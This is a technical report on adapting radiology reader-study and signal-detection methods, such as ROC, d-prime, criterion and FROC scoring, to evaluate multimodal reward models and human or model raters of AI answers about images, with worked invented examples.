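# Using Radiology Reader-Study Designs to Evaluate Multimodal Reward Models and Raters

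## Reader studies in radiology and raters of AI answers about images

A reader study measures how well people interpret medical images. Several readers, usually radiologists, look at the same patients' images and record their judgments. The investigators already know which patients had the disease, so they can calculate how often each reader was right and whether the readers did better with one scanner or software program than with another. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects this kind of evidence from companies that sell software for marking suspicious areas on scans, and its *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) gives guidance on how to collect it.

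AI developers have a similar measurement problem. Many AI systems now answer questions about pictures, and someone has to judge which answers are right. Developers assign some of this work to paid people and some to other models. Any person or model that judges answers is called a rater. Both kinds of rater make mistakes, which spread to new systems trained on their judgments.

Radiology researchers have spent decades measuring how well people find things in images, and their methods seem applicable to the people and models that rate AI answers about images. As of December 2026, however, nobody appears to have published a full reader-study analysis of such a model, so much of this application is still only proposed.

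### How a reader study works

*Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis* (Gallas, 2022) divides a reader study into a modality, a task, a set of readers and a set of cases. A case is one patient's images. Radiologists use "modality" to mean whatever the study compares, such as film and digital mammography. In AI it means a type of data, such as text, images or sound, so "reading condition" is less ambiguous.

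Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, tested whether a commercial program, Vis-BUS, helps radiologists tell malignant breast lesions from benign ones. They took 258 ultrasound examinations from one hospital's archive, 129 with a malignant lesion and 129 with a benign one. Pathology had confirmed every cancer. Of the benign lesions, 55 had been biopsied and the other 74 had stayed stable on imaging for at least a year. These diagnoses were the study's reference standard, meaning the answers it treated as true, and they did not depend on the radiologists being tested. Sometimes clinicians have to set the reference standard by looking at the images themselves. Under the FDA guidance, those clinicians should not also be readers in the study.

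Half of these patients had cancer, which makes the set convenient but somewhat artificial. When a disease is rare, a study in ordinary clinical conditions may need an impractical number of patients, so investigators add diseased cases. Readers who notice the high proportion may start to report disease more readily. Kwon and colleagues addressed this by telling their readers about the mix in advance.

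Six radiologists, with between 1 and 38 years of experience, then read all 258 cases independently. For each case, they decided whether to recall the patient for further work-up, drew a box around the lesion, and gave a score from −100 (definitely benign) to +100 (definitely malignant). The recall decisions are used to calculate sensitivity, the share of cancers a reader recalls, and specificity, the share of benign cases a reader does not recall. The scores rank the cases by suspicion, so an analyst can also draw the reader's ROC curve, which shows how hits and false alarms trade off as the recall threshold changes. The area under that curve, the AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of malignant from benign cases. Gallas advises investigators not to ask for true probabilities, since the score only has to put the cases in order.

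After two weeks, the same radiologists read the same cases again in a new random order, with the program's box and malignancy score on the screen. The two reading conditions are reading alone and reading with the program. The pooled AUC rose from 0.921 to 0.953, a gain of 0.032 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.050). Sensitivity and specificity also rose, but by amounts that chance could explain.

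The averages combine readers who performed quite differently. Without the program, one radiologist correctly left alone 76% of the benign lesions and another only 41%. With the program's help, the more experienced of the two breast specialists caught more cancers but also raised more false alarms, and her or his specificity fell from 75% to 64%. With six readers, one or two unusual ones can change the result. Kwon and colleagues therefore used an analysis that treats both readers and cases as samples from larger groups, so that the confidence interval should hold for other radiologists and patients. Multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) studies are designed to allow this kind of generalization. University of Iowa's *Software Background*, an introduction to two of the standard MRMC methods, describes the same layout as typical for the field, with several readers assessing every case under every condition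 and often rating their confidence that disease is present.

The 0.032 deserves some caution. All six radiologists read unaided first, so any gain from practice or memory is credited to the program. The FDA guidance recommends at least four weeks between sessions and describes a crossover design in which half the cases are read first with the aid and the other half first without it. The paper also lists Barreleye, the company that makes Vis-BUS, as an author affiliation.

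Even a careful reader study can produce different results from a clinical trial. Gallas describes VIPER, a laboratory study that used panels of 20 readers to compare digital and film mammography on the images of 716 women with dense breasts. The images came from a trial of 42,760 women, which had found an AUC of 0.78 for digital and 0.68 for film among women with dense breasts. VIPER found no difference between digital and film.

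### What reward models and model judges do

A multimodal reward model takes an image, a question and an answer, and returns a score for the answer. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) calls reward models in general "a learned proxy of human preferences". People mark which of two answers to a prompt they prefer. Developers fit the reward model to a large number of these choices, then use reinforcement learning to train the answering model towards high scores. According to *DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the reward model can also label new pairs in place of paid annotators and pick the best of several candidate answers to a user's question.

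The usual training rule, which Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, set out before proposing a variant, is the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here x is the image and question, y₁ the answer the person chose, y₂ the one they rejected, and r the model's score. The logistic function σ turns the gap between the scores into a probability that y₁ is the better answer. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If y₁ scores 2 higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss over many pairs, which pushes the scores of chosen answers above those of rejected ones.

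The loss depends only on the gap between two answers' scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer about one photograph doesn't change it. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that a score of 0.8 therefore has no stable meaning from one prompt to the next. A radiologist's +60, by contrast, should mean about the same thing for every patient. This difference matters when model scores are used to plot an ROC curve.

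A developer can also skip this training and ask a general vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, which answer is better. The model writes a verdict, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. This is a model judge in the narrow sense. Zhang and colleagues also describe an intermediate type that writes a critique and then gives a number. These categories overlap, since developers can train a model specifically to judge and use its verdicts as a reward. When comparing them with human raters, this report calls all of them "model judges".

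Human preferences are used to test reward models as well as to train them. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is a benchmark of 5,211 items, each with a chosen and a rejected answer to a prompt that includes an image. For general open-ended questions, three annotators judged whether each answer was correct and which was better, and the majority verdict became the label. The team discarded pairs if all three verdicts differed or if the majority saw no difference. It also told annotators to concentrate on major, objective errors, after some in a pilot had questioned whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. Most short questions came with an answer key, which determined the label.

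The score on such a benchmark is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the rater puts the chosen answer first. Guessing gives 50%. The best models Yasunaga and colleagues tried, in the versions available in December 2024, reached 72%. By April 2026, Yang and colleagues were reporting 82.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same benchmark. Newer collections, such as *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), extend the format to answers that are images.

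These percentages are hard to interpret because the ranking of two raters can depend on which benchmark's pairs are used. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5 scores higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on VL-RewardBench (75.0% to 68.6%) but lower on Multimodal RewardBench (64.6% to 78.2%).

Li and colleagues trained two small reward models on separate halves of a collection of altered captions. The two tie on a benchmark but differ by 6.4 points in judging hallucination, meaning statements about things that the image does not show. Li and colleagues then retrained their reward model on the answering model's own errors. When used to choose among candidate captions, the retrained version cut hallucination by 5.1 points on a standard measure, even though its score fell on every reward benchmark. At least in this case, choosing a rater by its benchmark score would have led to the wrong choice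 for this task.

Pairwise accuracy also omits the rater's confidence and the error's location in the image, both of which radiologists routinely record.

### The two fields side by side

An invented example makes the comparison concrete. A user uploads a photograph of a kitchen and asks an AI system to describe it. The answer makes eight claims:

1. The cupboards are white.
2. There is a window above the sink.
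3. Three mugs hang from hooks beside the window.
4. A wooden table stands in the middle of the room.
5. There is a bowl of lemons on the table.
6. A red kettle stands on the hob.
7. A striped towel hangs from the oven door.
8. The clock on the wall shows ten past four.

Seven of these claims are true. Claim 6 is false because the kettle on the hob is blue. Li and colleagues make their training pairs with edits of this size, for instance by changing a red fence in a caption to a blue one and leaving every other word alone. Pairing the kitchen answer with a copy that has "blue" in claim 6 would make a preference pair. On its own, the answer is closer to a radiologist's case, since there is one item to inspect and it may or may not have something wrong with it.

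| Radiology reader study | Study of raters | In the kitchen example |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Rater | A paid annotator or a model judge |
| Case: one patient's images | Item: an image, a question and an answer (or two answers) | The photograph, the request and the eight claims |
| Reading condition, such as with or without software | Interface or rubric | One verdict on the whole answer, or a separate verdict on each claim |
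| Disease | False claim | The "red" kettle |
| Truth panel, biopsy or follow-up | Reference standard | People who check all eight claims beforehand and do not serve as raters |

The confidence rating can also be used for AI answers. A rater would record how sure they are that the answer contains a false claim, rather than how likely cancer is.

Reading a radiology image is not exactly like rating an AI answer about an image. A radiologist searches the image for something wrong in it. A rater checking an answer about a photo of a kitchen is looking for a mismatch between a sentence and the photo, and has to go back and forth between the two to find it.

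### Four premises

The case for using radiology's methods rests on four premises. Each may not hold for every rater or every kind of question, and the following sections test each one.

1. **A false claim about an image is a fact that someone can establish apart from the rater under test.** The kettle is blue whatever any annotator thinks of the answer, much as a lesion is malignant whatever the radiologist writes down.

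2. **Raters and items are both samples, so both contribute uncertainty.** Suppose six annotators catch more false claims with a new rubric. Six other annotators might have gained less from it, and so might the same six with a different batch of photographs.

3. **Raters err through search and criterion as well as through lack of knowledge.** Practically every annotator can tell red from blue. One of them may still pass claim 6 because they never looked at the hob. Another may look, suspect that the kettle is blue, and let it go because the light is poor and they want to be surer before objecting. How much evidence of error a rater needs before objecting is that rater's criterion.

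4. **An analyst can treat a model as a reader.** Some radiology research already sets people and models the same task. In *From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction* (2026), a comparison of multimodal models with three radiologists on mammograms, the radiologists filled in a form that matched the models' output template and worked from the same short reference document. They saw neither the true diagnoses nor the models' answers.

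## Separating a rater's discrimination from its readiness to object

An annotator who passes the kitchen answer may have missed the error about the kettle, or may have suspected it and held back. A clearer photograph might help if she missed it, while a different instruction might be enough if she held back. Either problem lowers her share of correct verdicts, so we can't tell from that share which one she has.

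Signal detection theory describes a rater with two separate numbers, one for how well the rater tells flawed answers from sound ones and one for how readily the rater objects. Psychologists developed the theory to study how people make perceptual decisions under uncertainty, and radiology's ROC analysis is based on it.

### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

When a rater sees one answer at a time and either objects or lets it pass, the hit rate, H, is the share of flawed answers the rater objects to. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound answers the rater objects to. H is the same as a radiologist's sensitivity, and F is one minus specificity. Objecting to a flawed answer counts as a hit even if the rater picks the wrong claim, a weakness that location-based scoring addresses.

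The theory supposes that every answer gives the rater some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Flawed answers give more on average, but the amounts overlap, since a true claim about a dark corner can look more doubtful than a plausible false one. The rater objects whenever the evidence exceeds the criterion. If the amounts for flawed and for sound answers both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with the same spread, two formulas recover the rater's discrimination, d′, and criterion, c:

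d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [ z(H) + z(F) ]

The function z is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. It converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. The distance between the centres of the two distributions is d′, and c is the criterion's position relative to the midpoint between them. A rater with a positive c needs more evidence than the midpoint amount before objecting, and a rater with a negative c needs less.

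Here are two invented raters, each judging a set of answers of which half are flawed:

| | H | F | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 | 80% |
| Rater B | 0.50 | 0.046 | 1.68 | 0.84 | 73% |

A is right more often, but B is just as good at telling flawed answers from sound ones. If B used A's criterion for objecting, it would get A's results. Which rater is more accurate also depends on the share of answers that are flawed. If one in ten were flawed, A would still be right 80% of the time, but B would be right 91% of the time.

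Something close to this happened in *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026), which tested whether models could tell that a video had left out a moment of contact. Qwen2.5-72B was right 60% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 58%, and both had a d′ of 0.51. But Gemini said "yes, it was there" for 83% of the complete videos and also for 67% of the incomplete ones, which gives it a c of −0.70 against Qwen's +0.08. (A negative c here means readiness to say yes, because "yes" is the response that counts as a hit. The sign always depends on that choice.)

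*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which asked models whether two photographs showed the same individual animal, converts d′ into the accuracy of a rater with a neutral criterion. A d′ of 0.5 corresponds to 60%, 1 to 69%, 2 to 84% and 3 to 93%. Because z is infinite for rates of exactly 0 or 1, the paper also uses a standard correction that replaces x/n with (x + 0.5)/(n + 1).

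### From confidence ratings to an ROC curve

A yes-or-no verdict shows the rater at only one criterion, whereas suspicion scores show several. Suppose a rater scores ten flawed and ten sound answers from 1 (surely sound) to 5 (surely flawed). These counts are invented:

| Suspicion score | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sound answers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

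To draw the ROC curve, the analyst first counts only scores of 5 as objections, which gives H = 0.4 and F = 0. Lowering the cutoff to 4 adds objections to three more flawed answers and one sound one, so H = 0.7 and F = 0.1. A cutoff of 3 gives H = 0.8 and F = 0.3, and a cutoff of 2 gives H = 0.9 and F = 0.6. At a cutoff of 1, the rater objects to everything, so both are 1. The analyst then plots H against F and joins the points with straight lines, starting from (0, 0). The area under the curve is 0.84.

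Counting pairs gives the same number. Pairing each flawed answer with each sound one gives 100 pairs. The flawed answer has the higher suspicion score in 78 of them, the two tie in 12, and the sound answer scores higher in 10. Counting each tie as half gives 84 out of 100. The AUC is therefore the chance that a random flawed answer looks worse to the rater than a random sound one. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses the same formula, including half credit for ties, to check whether a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones.

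This calculation doesn't assume normal distributions. If the equal-variance normal assumption holds, the AUC equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The AUC is then 0.88 for both rater A and rater B.

Many studies ask for a verdict and then for confidence in that verdict. A rater who is 95% confident that an answer is sound belongs at the bottom of the suspicion scale, so the analyst has to remember to reverse the confidence ratings for "sound" verdicts before drawing the curve.

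*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes pilot work that shows how much confidence ratings can add to verdicts. Four commercial models judged whether German chat messages came from students or from an AI. No model labeled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI under any prompt, so all four look useless on their verdicts alone. But Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings gave AUCs between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt, while GPT-5.4-mini's gave 0.20 to 0.34. A lower cutoff would make Claude Opus 4.6 a fairly good detector, but it wouldn't help GPT-5.4-mini, whose ratings tended to put the messages in the wrong order. Laubrock points out that a bias towards one answer cannot push discrimination below chance, because it moves the criterion for all texts alike.

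### Why pairwise accuracy is a different measure

Pairwise accuracy, the usual score for reward models, compares two answers to the same prompt. It resembles the pair-counting version of the AUC, except that the AUC compares every flawed answer with every sound one, even when the answers are about different images.

Suppose a reward model scores the good and bad answers about one photograph 0.9 and 0.8, and those about another 0.4 and 0.3. It ranks both pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 100%. The pooled AUC compares each good answer with each bad one across both photographs. The good answer at 0.9 scores higher than both bad ones, but the good answer at 0.4 scores higher than only the one at 0.3, so three of the four comparisons are correct and the AUC is 0.75. No single cutoff separates the good answers from the bad ones. A cutoff of 0.6, for instance, accepts both answers about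 the first photograph and rejects both about the second.

Ordinary preference training does not prevent this because adding the same offset to the scores of all answers to a prompt does not change the Bradley–Terry loss. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, point out that such an offset also does not change pairwise accuracy or which answer to each prompt scores highest. A trained model still has an offset for each prompt, but the preference data did not determine it. In signal-detection terms, a developer who sets one score threshold for all prompts may be applying a different criterion to each image.

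This is harmless for picking the best of several answers to one question, but it matters when a developer uses a fixed score cutoff to block answers or filter a training set. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six text-only reward models on HelpSteer, a collection of answers with human helpfulness ratings. Thresholds that kept 30% of the answers in one half of the collection kept 26% to 35% of the other half. On its successor, HelpSteer2, the same thresholds kept 46% to 60% of the answers for five of the six models.

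Some of that jump could be real, since HelpSteer2's answers may be better. But differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores on HelpSteer2, and for essentially none of the variation in the human ratings. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports a similar problem with languages. Reward models score some languages higher overall, so a single threshold accepts answers in those languages more often. Subtracting each language's average score makes the averages equal, but acceptance rates can still differ because scores are more spread out in some languages than in others.

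The two measures can also rank models differently. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models with and without a term that ties each prompt's average score to its average human rating. At the larger of two model sizes, pairwise accuracy was slightly higher without the term (76.1% against 75.3%). But when they pooled all the answers and kept the top 30%, the version with the term selected answers rated 0.118 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4. The gain was small but appeared in every matched training run.

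A pooled measure can mislead in the other direction, by overstating how well a rater chooses among answers to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 text prompts. Its scores correlated 0.47 with the reference labels over all the answers but 0.27 within prompts, and picking its top-scoring answer captured only 21% of the improvement from perfect picking. Much of the overall agreement came from recognising which prompts tended to get good answers, which doesn't help in choosing among one prompt's answers. So a developer should look at pooled AUC when they need a filter, and at pairwise accuracy when they need to choose between answers to the same prompt.

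The offsets are hard to fix. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends using a calibration layer to convert reward scores into probabilities before using them for safety gating. But if that layer applies the same increasing function to every score, it can't change their order, and the AUC in the two-photograph example stays at 0.75. Subtracting each prompt's typical score does change the order across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried this, using reference answers from other models to estimate the typical score, and the selected answers got worse for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The offsets apparently contained useful information about which prompts had good answers, along with any noise.

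Training on absolute labels looks more promising. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on four grades of user satisfaction rather than on pairs. On 948 separate conversations, its pooled AUC was higher than those of conventional models trained on preference pairs. However, the same automated pipeline produced both the training grades and the test labels, which gave the new model an advantage. Another option is to collect different pairs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that the theory does not require compared responses to share a prompt. For visual answers, annotators could be asked which of two descriptions fits its own photograph better, and enough such comparisons would fix the offsets relative to one another. Annotators might find the question odd, so it would need a trial.

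### What signal-detection studies of models have found

Researchers published several signal-detection studies of language models in 2026. The one closest to a reader study comes from Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*. They showed 19 vision-language models 198 portraits, one at a time, and asked whether each was a real photograph or AI-generated. An earlier experiment had put the same question to 1,667 adults, using 20 portraits per person from the same pool. With "AI" as the response that counts as a hit, the two strongest models compare with young adults like this:

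| Rater | d′ | c | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in their 20s | 2.33 | about 0 | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.13 | +0.44 | 92.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.41 | −0.97 | 88.6% |

Balanced accuracy gives real and AI portraits equal weight. Claude Fable 5 had the higher d′ of the two models, but its balanced accuracy was about the same as that of a person in their twenties because it flagged 23% of the real portraits along with all 132 AI ones. With a neutral criterion, its d′ of 3.41 would give a balanced accuracy of about 96%. Other models had criteria further from neutral. Claude Opus 4.8 (c = −1.10) flagged more than two thirds of the real photographs, and Llama 4 Maverick (c = +1.45) passed nearly everything as real.

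The value of 3.41 is only a rough estimate. Claude Fable 5 missed none of the AI portraits, so the formula uses a hit rate corrected for extreme values, and the correction depends on the number of images. If it had caught ten times as many AI portraits without a miss, the same formula would give about 4.1.

The contrast with people is also less clear than it looks. Kim and colleagues stress that human criteria sit near zero at every age, but those figures are age-group averages, in which people who lean in opposite directions cancel out. Each model is measured individually. The portrait results show that a model can discriminate well on images and still place its criterion badly, but not how models behave when they check a written answer against an image.

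The other studies used text only. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a rater's work, since its five models reviewed another assistant's recommendations. The study used 19 tasks built from restaurant reviews. Each recommendation either met all of a user's requirements or broke exactly one, and the models always saw the review that revealed the problem. The study varied the procedural trace, an account of the steps the assistant had supposedly taken. The trace ranged from nothing to a long walkthrough that, for the flawed recommendations, included a false claim that the assistant had verified the broken requirement.

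A confident trace made the reviewers more suspicious. Over 4,551 judgments, they caught nearly every error regardless of the trace. When the restaurant reviews weren't labeled by restaurant, false alarms rose from 39% with no trace to 60% with the longest one, and accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. The criterion moved from −0.94 to −1.58. Most of the change came from three open-weight models. Qwen3-next-80b went from wrongly rejecting 58% of the sound recommendations to 96%, while two Claude Opus models rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

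Chen and colleagues conclude that the trace shifted the reviewers' criterion without changing their discrimination. The false alarms are clear, but they don't fully support that conclusion. Because hits were at the ceiling, the same numbers could result if the reviewers started objecting on less evidence or if the sound recommendations started to look worse to them. The reviewers' stated reasons suggest some of both. Without labels, about 60% of the false alarms came with a complaint that the reviewer couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about, which is a problem with the evidence. Labels removed that complaint entirely, but Qwen3-next-80b's false-alarm rate still rose from 25% to 65% as the traces got longer.

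A similar experiment with images would be easy to run, because many multimodal models already write out their reasoning before they answer. The errors would need to be hard enough to spot that raters miss some of them.

Other studies suggest several more things that can move a model's criterion:

- **What the prompt says about the mix.** Laubrock gave six open-weight models and their post-trained versions (post-training turns a raw language model into an assistant) a stated share of AI-written texts. The raw models adjusted their answers by less than an ideal observer would, and most of the post-trained ones by more. Telling a model judge how many flawed answers to expect may therefore make it overreact, which bears on what a study should disclose about its share of flawed items. Post-training also lowered d′ on these texts, by 0.34 on average, although it improved several models' judgments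 of whether negated statements were true.

- **Training that targets the criterion.** Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked 44 open models whether using some tool would be wise in a described situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. Most models said yes too rarely. For four of them, the team nudged the internal activations towards "yes" and then trained a copy to imitate the nudged version. The criterion moved and discrimination did not change significantly, although for two of the four the data couldn't rule out a modest change.

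- **The word the rater has to say.** Dong and colleagues also reversed the question, so that "no" meant go ahead. For four of the 16 models they tested this way, most of the apparent caution turned out to be a liking for the word "no". A study of model judges could ask half the time whether an answer contains an error and half the time whether it is free of errors.

People's criteria move as well, as radiologists' seem to when a chest film already shows one abnormality.

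Sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, can change a model's discrimination as well as its criterion. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found both effects when testing three small models on trivia questions, across 168,000 trials at seven temperatures. Each model's evidence was the probability it had assigned to its own answer, and the AUC measured how well those probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones. For the raw version of Llama 3 8B, the AUC rose from 0.75 at the lowest temperature to 0.86 at the highest, while the share of correct answers fell from 59% to 34%.

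Cacioli also checked the equal-variance assumption behind the formula for d′. If it holds, a plot of z(H) against z(F) is a straight line with a slope of 1. The slopes were between 0.52 and 0.84. For an invented rater whose line has a slope of 0.6 and an intercept of 1.2, the formula gives a d′ of 1.54 at F = 0.20 and 1.87 at F = 0.046, even though only the criterion has changed. Cacioli's models were rating their own answers, and models that rate other people's answers may be different. But most of the d′ values in these studies come from a single pair of H and F, so small differences between raters with very different criteria may not mean much. The AUC is safer where confidence ratings are available.

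### When a rater will only ever use one threshold

A developer who deploys a rater has to choose one threshold, and may reasonably wonder why the rest of the curve matters. What counts in use is the cost of the mistakes. If p is the share of answers that are flawed, the expected cost per answer is

p × (1 − H) × (cost of a miss) + (1 − p) × F × (cost of a false alarm)

When half the answers are flawed, rater A has a lower total penalty than rater B if misses and false alarms count equally. B has the lower total once a false alarm counts about twice as much as a miss. Chen and colleagues make the same calculation for their reviewers. Per 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, adding a detailed trace raises the total penalty from 202 to 300 units if each mistake counts as one unit. The trace is worth adding only if a miss counts about fifteen times as much as a false alarm.

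If nobody can change a rater's threshold, the harm from its errors at that threshold is the right thing to report. But developers can adjust most raters by moving the cutoff on a score or rewriting the instructions, and the curve shows the hit rate available at each false-alarm rate. A developer who compares A and B only at their current thresholds could discard B when it needed only a small change in threshold.

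The objection does apply to the AUC as a summary, because two curves can cross. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that rater C catches 60% of flawed answers at a 5% false-alarm rate but improves only slowly after that, with an AUC of 0.78. Rater D catches 40% at the same rate but 95% once false alarms reach 30%, with an AUC of 0.86. D has the better AUC, but a developer who can't tolerate more than 5% false alarms should choose C. A partial AUC handles this by measuring the area only over the relevant range of false-alarm rates. Up to F = 0.05, C has 30% of the maximum possible area and D has 20%. The investigator needs to fix the range before seeing the results, because otherwise it's easy to find one that favours the preferred rater.

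### When the confidence ratings are poor

A model's ratings may also be too coarse for a useful ROC curve. Landesberg's judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and two answers to the same prompt tied about two thirds of the time. A bare yes-or-no verdict gives a curve with a single point between its corners and an area of (1 + H − F)/2. That area is 0.80 for rater A and 0.73 for rater B, the same as their accuracies on an evenly split set. An AUC from bare verdicts therefore still depends on the rater's criterion, although the AUC was supposed to remove that dependence.

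Model judges, unlike human raters, offer a way around this through their output probabilities. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) takes the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no" just before its verdict and divides the "yes" probability by their sum. This gives a continuous score, but it requires access to the model's output probabilities. *TrustJudge* (2025) similarly averages all the numerical scores the model might have given, weighted by their probabilities, instead of keeping only the most likely one.

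When the probabilities are hidden, a developer can ask for several ratings and average them, but many ties can remain. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski averaged ten ratings per answer from two Claude models and still found ties in 27% and 36% of pairs. Landesberg reduced ties from 60% to 4% by asking the judge to compare two answers directly, and the judge's agreement with the reference rose from 60.5% to 80.6%, counting ties as half right. Direct comparison works well for choosing between two answers, but it doesn't show whether either one is good enough to pass.

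*RewardVerse* (2026) found that most of six existing video reward models gave scores that were bunched in a narrow range or far from human ratings. Bunching doesn't affect the AUC if the scores stay in the same order, but it makes a threshold borrowed from another model useless.

Discrimination is harder to separate from readiness to object when a rater's confidence has almost nothing to do with whether it is right. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-next-80b's stated confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Gemma-3-27b was 15.7 points less confident in its wrongful rejections than in its correct acceptances. Among the models that Kim and colleagues tested, most of those from June 2026 were hardly more confident when right than when wrong, but three of the five from July showed gaps of 8 to 12 points.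 It seems worth checking this gap in a small pilot before paying for a full set of ratings, because the stated confidence of a rater like Qwen3-next-80b would give little more than one usable point on the curve.

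## Whether the rater found the right error and used the image

An annotator may reject the kitchen answer because she thinks it gets the clock wrong, and still score a hit even though she missed the error about the kettle. A model judge can make the same mistake, and it can also judge the answer by its wording without using the photograph.

Radiologists check whether readers found the right thing by asking them to point at it. They rarely need to check whether readers used the images, since a radiologist has little else to go on. Tests of image use come from AI research, and they are newer and harder to interpret.

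### Marking the error as well as reporting it

In *The FROC paradigm and visual search*, a chapter of an online textbook on reader studies, Chakraborty points out that ordinary ROC scoring gives equal credit to an expert who found the lesion and a novice who mistook normal tissue for one, which makes the difference between them harder to detect. In one comparison in *Investigation of methods for analyzing location specific observer performance data* (2008), ROC analysis had a 24% chance of detecting a real difference, while a method that used location had a 41% chance.

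Radiologists collect locations in several ways:

- In a location ROC (LROC) study, the reader rates the whole case and then marks the single most suspicious place. The mark is compulsory, even if nothing looks suspicious.
- In a free-response ROC (FROC) study, the reader makes as many marks as she likes, or none, and gives each mark its own rating.
- In a region-of-interest study, the investigator divides the image into regions and the reader rates every one.

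The investigator then has to decide how close a mark must be to a lesion to count as finding it. For a round lesion 10 mm across, Chakraborty suggests accepting any mark within 10 mm of its centre. He treats the size of this region as a clinical judgment and advises asking an independent radiologist about doubtful marks instead of applying a rigid rule. *FROC curves without arbitrary scoring of marks* argues that an arbitrary radius makes the resulting curve arbitrary.

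An FROC curve plots the share of lesions found against the number of false marks per case. The number of false marks has no upper limit, so the curve can extend indefinitely to the right, and a reader can increase the area under it by making more false marks. A perfect reader, who finds every lesion without a false mark, gets a vertical line with no area under it. In *Empirical plots from FROC data*, another chapter of the textbook, Chakraborty compares the area under the FROC curve with the ordinary AUC for 20 combinations of reader and condition and finds almost no relationship.

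His alternative, the AFROC curve, replaces the horizontal axis with the share of disease-free cases that have at least one mark at or above the threshold, so both axes run from 0 to 1. The area under the curve is the probability that a lesion gets a higher rating than the highest-rated mark on a disease-free case. Unmarked lesions and unmarked cases count as having the lowest possible rating, and ties count as half.

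Published studies often call this kind of analysis JAFROC. The "JA" stands for jackknife, which recalculates the area with each case left out in turn to estimate how much each case contributes. Chakraborty's *DBM method background* explains that five readers judging 200 cases under two conditions produce only ten areas, but the jackknife turns these into 2,000 case-level values, enough for standard statistics. The jackknife works for any single-number measure, so an investigator can switch to location-based scoring without changing the rest of the analysis.

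Descriptions of the JAFROC measure vary slightly. *Computer-aided detection of brain metastasis on 3D MR imaging* defines it as the probability that lesions get higher ratings than non-lesion marks, but doesn't mention that only the highest-rated mark on each disease-free case counts.

### Scoring two raters who both reject the kitchen answer

The natural places to mark in an AI answer are its claims. Suppose two annotators, Maya and Tom, check the kitchen answer and four correct answers about other photographs. They mark any claim they think is false and rate their suspicion from 1 to 4.

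Maya gives the red kettle a 4. Tom mixes up the clock's hands, reads the time as twenty past two, and gives the clock claim a 4. Each also gives a 2 to one true claim in a sound answer and leaves the other three sound answers unmarked.

| | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the kitchen answer | Hit | Hit |
| LROC result for the kitchen answer | Correct location | Wrong location |
| Errors found (FROC) | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
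| False marks per answer (FROC) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| AUC, using each answer's highest mark | 1 | 1 |
| AFROC area | 1 | 0.375 |

Both raters have a perfect AUC because each rated the kitchen answer higher than any sound answer. Tom didn't mark the kettle error, so in the AFROC calculation he gets half a point for each of the three sound answers he left unmarked and nothing for the one he marked. His score is 1.5 out of 4, or 0.375, while a rater who marked nothing would get 0.5.

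Tom's false mark about the clock doesn't lower his AFROC area, because AFROC counts false marks only on sound answers. A variant called AFROC1 also counts them on flawed answers, which lowers his area to 0.30. Chakraborty has doubts about counting the same case as both a hit and a false alarm. In *Empirical plots*, though, he suggests that AFROC1 may be useful when every case contains a lesion. Long AI-written descriptions could come close to that, since few may be free of errors.

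Some errors also matter more than others. If an answer gets the kettle's colour wrong and says the hob is off when a ring is lit, an investigator might give the colour error a weight of 0.1 and the hob error 0.9. Weighted AFROC requires the weights within each case to add up to 1, so an answer with twenty errors counts no more than an answer with one. Chakraborty saw how serious a problem unequal counts could be when a researcher asked him about bone scans, where one patient may have a few lesions and another a hundred.

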